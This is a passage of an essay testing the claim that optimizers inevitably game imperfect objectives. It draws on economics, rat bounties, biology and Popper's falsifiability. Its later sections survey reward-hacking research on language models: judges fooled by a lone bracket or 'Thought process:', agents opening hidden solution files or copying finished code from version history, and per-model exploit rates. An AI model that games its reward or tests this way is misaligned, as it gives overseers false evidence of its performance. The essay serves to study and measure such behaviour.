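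A method that changes behaviour more isn't necessarily more exposed to a flaw in the score either. Suppose a model gives three worthless answers equally often, and the score overrates the second by one point. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, and another can shift them only to 33%, 40% and 27%. The first method's change is larger, but it makes the overrated answer less likely. The score therefore exceeds true quality by at most 0.33 on average under the first method, which is the gap before any change, but by as much as 0.40 under the second.

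These numbers are invented, so they can't confirm the general thesis or count against it. But they give a reason to doubt that evidence about one method applies to the others.

### Paying for part of a job

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model is about workers whose employers can measure only part of the job. Wang and Huang adapted it for their theory of reward hacking.

Suppose a teacher is content to work 30 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between test practice and reasoning skills. Pupils need both, so let their benefit be √(practice × reasoning), with each measured in hours. The school asks for an even split, which gives a benefit of √(15 × 15) = 15. Then the school introduces a bonus for test scores. An hour of practice now pays better than an hour of reasoning, so the teacher works 36 hours and spends them all on practice. Scores go up, but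 the benefit falls to √(36 × 0) = 0.

When a worker cares only about total effort, as this teacher does, any bonus, however small, causes the shift. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract in this case may be a fixed wage with no bonus. The shift is smaller if test practice becomes tedious or the teacher values reasoning for its own sake. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, a bonus can improve both.

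The model supports the idea that stronger pressure on an incomplete measure can do harm, and it requires no assumptions about algorithms. But as in Wang and Huang's version, the harm comes from neglect of an unmeasured task, not from a hack, and it depends on a trade-off between the tasks.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, report that economic models of this family repeatedly imply that the easier a measure is to distort, the weaker the reward for it should be. They use this to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance. If they are right, the widespread use of fixed wages is evidence that employers expect gaming. The evidence is indirect, because it assumes that competition has eliminated worse ways of paying people.

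### Dead rats and lunchtime typing

John and colleagues make the much broader claim that organizations, markets, brains and living things all show the same phenomenon, which they call *proxy failure*. In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. The regulator may be a government, a firm or a peahen choosing a mate.

The opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying for tails. People delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps left alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, they released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

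Cases like this help test a rival explanation that the classical collections could not rule out, which is that gaming requires automatic scoring and thousands of fast trials that nobody watches. People in Hanoi gamed the scheme even though officials counted the tails by hand, the scheme ran for months, and anybody could see the tailless rats.

But the residents didn't need thousands of trials, because they understood the scheme. Mihnea Moldoveanu, in one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, describes a salesperson who sells $4 million worth of goods a year. The quarterly commission is 10% on the first million, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. Four equal quarters earn the salesperson $400,000, but closing every sale in the same quarter earns $650,000. The salesperson can work this out from the commission rates alone. The organizational cases therefore show that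 an optimizer that can plan doesn't need fast, unsupervised repetition to game a scheme. They leave open what a search without understanding would do if its trials were slow and people watched each one.

Unlike the Lego arm, people also have interests of their own, and the residents who farmed rats may have cared little about the officials' goal. Moldoveanu thinks agents can almost always game a measure because employers hire them for knowing more about the work than the employer does. John and colleagues reply that agents don't need to be sophisticated, since selection can favour whatever raises the proxy.

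John and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the phrase "proxy failure" suggests. They say that pressure away from the goal arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. Whether the proxy actually fails depends on what resists that pressure. A firm whose internal targets lead it to make useless products will go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to watch those targets. The pressure therefore doesn't necessarily make a measure useless (interview, University of Bonn, 2023). Their claim supports the thesis as a tendency, not as a universal rule. They also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their suggestion that more complex systems are more prone to failure.

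The examples have the same weakness as the lists of gaming by machines, because the researchers chose them to illustrate failure. Some are also hard to verify. Typists at Lincoln Electric, whose pay depended on keystrokes, apparently tapped a single key over and over during their lunch hour. John and colleagues say the story of a Soviet factory that met its nail-weight target by making one gigantic nail is apocryphal.

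Organizations also played a part in forming the thesis. Goodhart's law, on which Amodei and colleagues drew, comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Anyone who knew the law would have recognized the boat in the lagoon as another instance. No bug or learning algorithm connects organizations to the machine cases, so the causes are independent, but organizations can't serve as a surprise confirmation of an idea that partly came from them.

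### Whose goal does a peacock's tail serve?

Examples from biology at least can't be explained by someone cheating on purpose. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males, and biologists often take the red pigments, called carotenoids, to be a sign of health. Some male fish have evolved to make different pigments that look similar and are possibly easier to make. Some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment, and in either case the females can't always see the difference.

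The regulator can evolve too. In early pregnancy, the mother's body originally used one of her own hormones as a sign that an embryo was viable. Primate embryos evolved to produce a hormone that mimics it, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers then evolved to require more of it. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a *proxy treadmill*. In the classical cases, by contrast, the objective stayed fixed until a person revised it.

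Failure is harder to define in biology than in engineering, because there is no designer whose intention settles the matter. John and colleagues describe opossums that give birth to more young than they have teats. One researcher saw 18 newborns compete for 13 teats. The first to reach a teat survive, and John and colleagues argue that this favours strong forearms over general health. The ecologist Peter Nonacs objects in his commentary that a newborn that won a teat but died young would leave no descendants. Selection should therefore produce the best balance between strong arms and later survival, which also suits the mother. Similarly, he argues that if a peahen's goal is to have many grandchildren, a mate with a splendid tail is a good choice, because her sons will inherit it and attract mates.

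John and colleagues answer that no goal is the correct one, and that a trait can succeed for an individual while harming the species. They accept that one can always find a goal by which a system has not failed. This is a reasonable way to do biology, but it makes the biological cases a poor test of the general thesis. Popov's goal, a stacked brick, did not depend on what the arm did. But if researchers can choose the goal after seeing the animal, they can usually find one that the animal fails to serve.

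Nonacs offers a better example of gaming, one in which the proxy keeps working. Many poisonous animals have bright warning colours, and many harmless species have evolved to look like them. Predators that avoid bright prey therefore miss a lot of safe meals. But a predator that ignored the colours would sometimes eat something poisonous, which can harm it far more than missing a meal. The signal rarely stops working, even when most of the animals that display it are harmless.

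Natural selection is also not a fully independent test, because it was the model for evolutionary search, which produced many of the classical cases. Mimics and red fish show that the pattern doesn't depend on programmers or simulators, but they can't show that it extends beyond selection, because selection produced them too.

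## Could the thesis be shown false?

A defender of the general thesis can define any of the words "strong", "imperfect" and "game" so that its universal version is true whatever happens. A biologist who chooses an animal's goal after watching the animal has similar freedom, and can usually make it look like a success or a failure.

### True by definition

People often discover that an objective is flawed only when an optimizer exploits it. If they call an objective imperfect only after an optimizer has exploited it, then it is true by definition that optimizers have gamed every imperfect objective.

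Formal definitions can have a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if the best policy by the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy overall:

J_true(best policy by the proxy) < J_true(best policy by the true reward).

By this definition, a perfect optimizer of a misspecified proxy always falls short of the goal, so no experiment could produce a counterexample. The definition suits a paper about repairing bad proxies. But it leaves out harmless imperfections, such as the cleaning robot's 1% error about the kitchen, so we can't use it to test whether imperfections are usually harmful.

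The definition of "strong" can become circular too. Only one of six searches found the million-point bug in *Q\*bert*, and a defender of the thesis could call that search strong because it found the bug and the other five weak because they didn't. The philosopher Karl Popper discusses the same move in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Some philosophers held that a clock is "accurate" only if measurements made with it agree with the laws of mechanics. On that view, no clock measurement could count against mechanics, because any clock that produced a conflicting measurement would be classed as inaccurate.

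"Gaming" is the hardest of the three words to define. Krakovna and colleagues had no "objective way to distinguish" hacks from surprising solutions, and put AlphaGo's Move 37 and the flipped Lego brick at opposite ends of one spectrum. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define gaming as an action that scores highly and that developers or users did not intend. Move 37 would be gaming if "unintended" meant unforeseen, because nobody foresaw it. If the word means unwanted, the move is not gaming, because it helped to win the game. But then whether something counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted, and they may decide that only after seeing the result.

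A goal written down in advance separates these two cases. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go by the rules, and Move 37 served that goal. For the brick, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the top face to be above the bottom face and the brick to line up with the one below. The flipped brick fails both requirements. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar *counterfactual test*, under which a response is a hack if it earns reward while the loophole exists but not after researchers remove it. The test can't settle cases like Eurisko's fleet, where people disagree about the intended goal, and it works only for a loophole that somebody has identified.

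### When no exploit appears

Even if everyone agrees on what the terms mean and an optimizer then does its job as intended, a defender of the thesis can still reply that the optimizer was too weak, that it needed more training, or that nobody noticed the exploit.

Earlier cases give each reply some support. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents went wrong only with a larger network or longer training, and the trick with alternating food and poison could have gone unnoticed. But if a defender can use these replies without limit, the thesis can't be shown false, because the defender can count an arm that flips the brick as confirmation and dismiss an arm that stacks it as too weak to find the flip.

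In *Science as Falsification*, Popper (1963) made this complaint about psychoanalysis. Freud's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, by repression, and a man who gives his life to save the child, by sublimation. Popper concluded that a theory compatible with every possible event is not scientific, however many confirmations its supporters see.

The universal version of the thesis can be unfalsifiable even when its defenders argue in good faith. It can mean that for every imperfect objective, some level of optimization leads to gaming. No finite number of trials can refute that, because a higher level is always possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one here doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

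Popper did not object to every rescue of a theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Popper's rule in *Falsifiability* is that an added hypothesis must make the theory easier to test, as this one did. The three replies can meet the same standard:

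| Reply | Form that avoids a test | Form that adds a test |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer was too weak | A stronger one would find an exploit | Any optimizer above a stated score on other tasks will find one |
| Training was too short | An exploit would appear eventually | One will appear within a stated number of steps |
| Nobody noticed | The exploit is there somewhere | A stated check of the recorded behaviour will reveal it |

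The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper gave up on theories too quickly. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he pointed out that scientists keep good theories when facts contradict them, and that every theory has unsolved problems. He judged a line of research by whether it predicts surprising new facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back as he had said, after his death. Marxists, by contrast, explained their failed predictions with hypotheses "cooked up after the event", he wrote.

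By Lakatos's standard, one objective that optimizers failed to game would not refute the general thesis. A defender who kept explaining such cases but never predicted a new exploit would have a much weaker case. Lakatos allows people to keep working on a struggling theory if they keep its record public, and for this thesis the record would have to include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Predictions that can fail

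A defender can reasonably object that a claim about a limit can be informative even if no single case could refute it. The ideal gas law is exact only as the pressure of a gas approaches zero, which no laboratory reaches. Physicists can still test it, because theory also gives the rate at which the error should shrink. At low pressures, halving the pressure should usually halve the error. If the general thesis described how gaming depends on the optimizer and the objective, it could make risky predictions too, even if nobody built an optimizer of unlimited strength.

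Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made predictions of this kind. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge of its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For 14 types of worthless answer, the researchers measured how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it, before training began. The product of the two rates, multiplied by the 256 answers in each training step, is the answer's *exposure*. For example, if the model gives an answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is

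0.04 × 0.6 × 256 ≈ 6

undeserved rewards per step. The researchers expected training to exploit the answer with the highest exposure first.

The untrained model hardly ever gave the exploit answers, so in 33 of the 36 main runs Lyu and colleagues first taught it to give them occasionally. An exploit took hold in 12 runs, and the first to do so was always the answer with the highest exposure. The answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

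They then recorded predictions for ten further runs and named the first exploit correctly in nine. Six of these runs pitted just two worthless answers against each other, so guessing would have got all six right one time in 64. (The six runs repeated three pairings, so one in eight may be a fairer figure.)

The runs without an exploit are just as useful. No exploit appeared in the 12 runs on easy problems, where the judge accepted most of the model's answers anyway, so one more accepted answer had less influence on training. There was also no exploit in the three runs where the researchers had not taught the model any worthless answers, although the judge in those runs was the most vulnerable of the main four.

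A defender could say that these three runs were too short, and exposure can be used to test that claim. Without the added teaching, exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted every worthless answer. In the main runs, no exploit took hold before it had collected at least 234 rewards. Collecting that many at a constant 0.03 per step would take about 7,800 steps, and the runs lasted 300. The true figure would probably be lower, because each reward makes the answer more common, but a defender could calculate it and then run the experiment for that long.

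Timing is predictable in programming tasks as well. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs with two built-in loopholes and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the onset for a larger model under eight new training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. The onset depended on the model's hacking rate before training and also on settings such as the order of the problems.

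Lyu et al. and Deng et al. predicted how optimizers would exploit loopholes the researchers already knew about. The general thesis also requires predictions about loopholes nobody knows about.

### A test of the thesis

A testable version would have the form "optimizers of at least this strength will game at least this share of objectives with at least this much error". To test it, researchers could collect 100 objectives that engineers had written for their own purposes and have each engineer write down the intended goal before training.

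The researchers would then measure each objective's error by comparing its scores with careful human judgements of sample behaviour. The sample has to include strange behaviour that the optimizer could produce, as well as ordinary behaviour, because an objective that scores ordinary behaviour accurately can still be exploited. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested judged 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, but training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had made it from another judge, which was right only 93.3% of the time, but training exploited that one in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one did so on 13%.

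Testing the thesis requires a measure of optimizer strength that doesn't depend on gaming. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. They reported how often each of 12 language models used a loophole and how often it won without using one. Across the models, these average rates had a correlation of about 0.33, which falls to 0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma. This is little evidence that stronger models game more, but the other 11 models were fairly similar in strength. Models also used loopholes more often in harder games, so the games they played without loopholes may have been easier than average. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring strength on separate tasks that have no loopholes. They should also train each optimizer on the same objective for several lengths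 of time, since the thesis concerns the pressure on an objective as well as general ability.

Popper insisted that people agree beforehand on what would refute a theory, so researchers have to define gaming before they see the results. This is easy for planted loopholes. Roth and colleagues, for instance, count any attempt to open the hidden solution file as gaming. Even simple rules need checking, though. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reviewed 50 runs flagged by automatic rules and found three doubtful ones, in which the agent listed a folder's contents without using what it saw. For unplanted loopholes, reviewers who don't know the optimizer's strength could compare its behaviour with the written goal. The researchers would then close the suspected loophole and check whether the behaviour still scored well.

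The experiment should include both planted and unplanted loopholes because they address different doubts. If an optimizer finds the planted ones, it is strong enough to find at least some exploits. Planted loopholes also show how much the reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers notice 18 of 20 planted exploits and nine unplanted ones. If both kinds are equally easy to notice, there were probably about ten unplanted exploits, so the reply that "nobody noticed" can account for about one more case.

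Planted loopholes alone would not be enough to test the thesis, because designers plant only what they can think of. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during early training and evaluation, programming agents copied finished code from a project's version history, leftover build files and duplicate folders. The team then removed the files.

Finally, the researchers would have to publish every run. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that a report on reward hacking state what it counts as a case, whether the system could inspect the tests, how many independent runs the researchers did, how they identified exploits, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole.

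### What would count against each version

| Version | What it must predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some strong optimizer games some imperfect objective | No new trial could, since documented cases already establish it |
| Frequency | Gaming of a stated share of ordinary objectives, such as more than half, at a stated strength | A share clearly below that |
| Universal | Gaming of every objective above a stated error, at a stated strength | One such objective that repeatedly escapes gaming |

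If optimizers gamed 20 of the 100 objectives, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%, and the claim that they game more than half would have failed. One counterexample would refute the claim that they always find loopholes, but Popper required a refuting effect to be reproducible, so a single run that happened to miss the loophole would not be enough. A defender who can't say how strong an optimizer must be could predict a trend instead. For example, a prediction that ten times as much training will raise the rate of gaming from 20% to 50% would fail if the rate stayed at 20%.

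Several known results bear on the universal and frequency versions, but none bears on the existence version. Unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, and Goodhart's law has a benign form, so the universal version is false if it covers every imperfect objective. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in only 19.3% of cases, which also counts against the universal version and, for the random problems they tested, against "usually". Four proxies caused no drop in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but this is weaker evidence against both versions because the networks may have been too small and the researchers chose the proxies. For language models, Thaman found exploit rates far below "usually" on tasks with available shortcuts. The rates of the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But zero exploits in 75 independent trials would be compatible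 with a true rate of almost 4%, and models with rates near zero on the standard tasks used exploits more often on harder ones.
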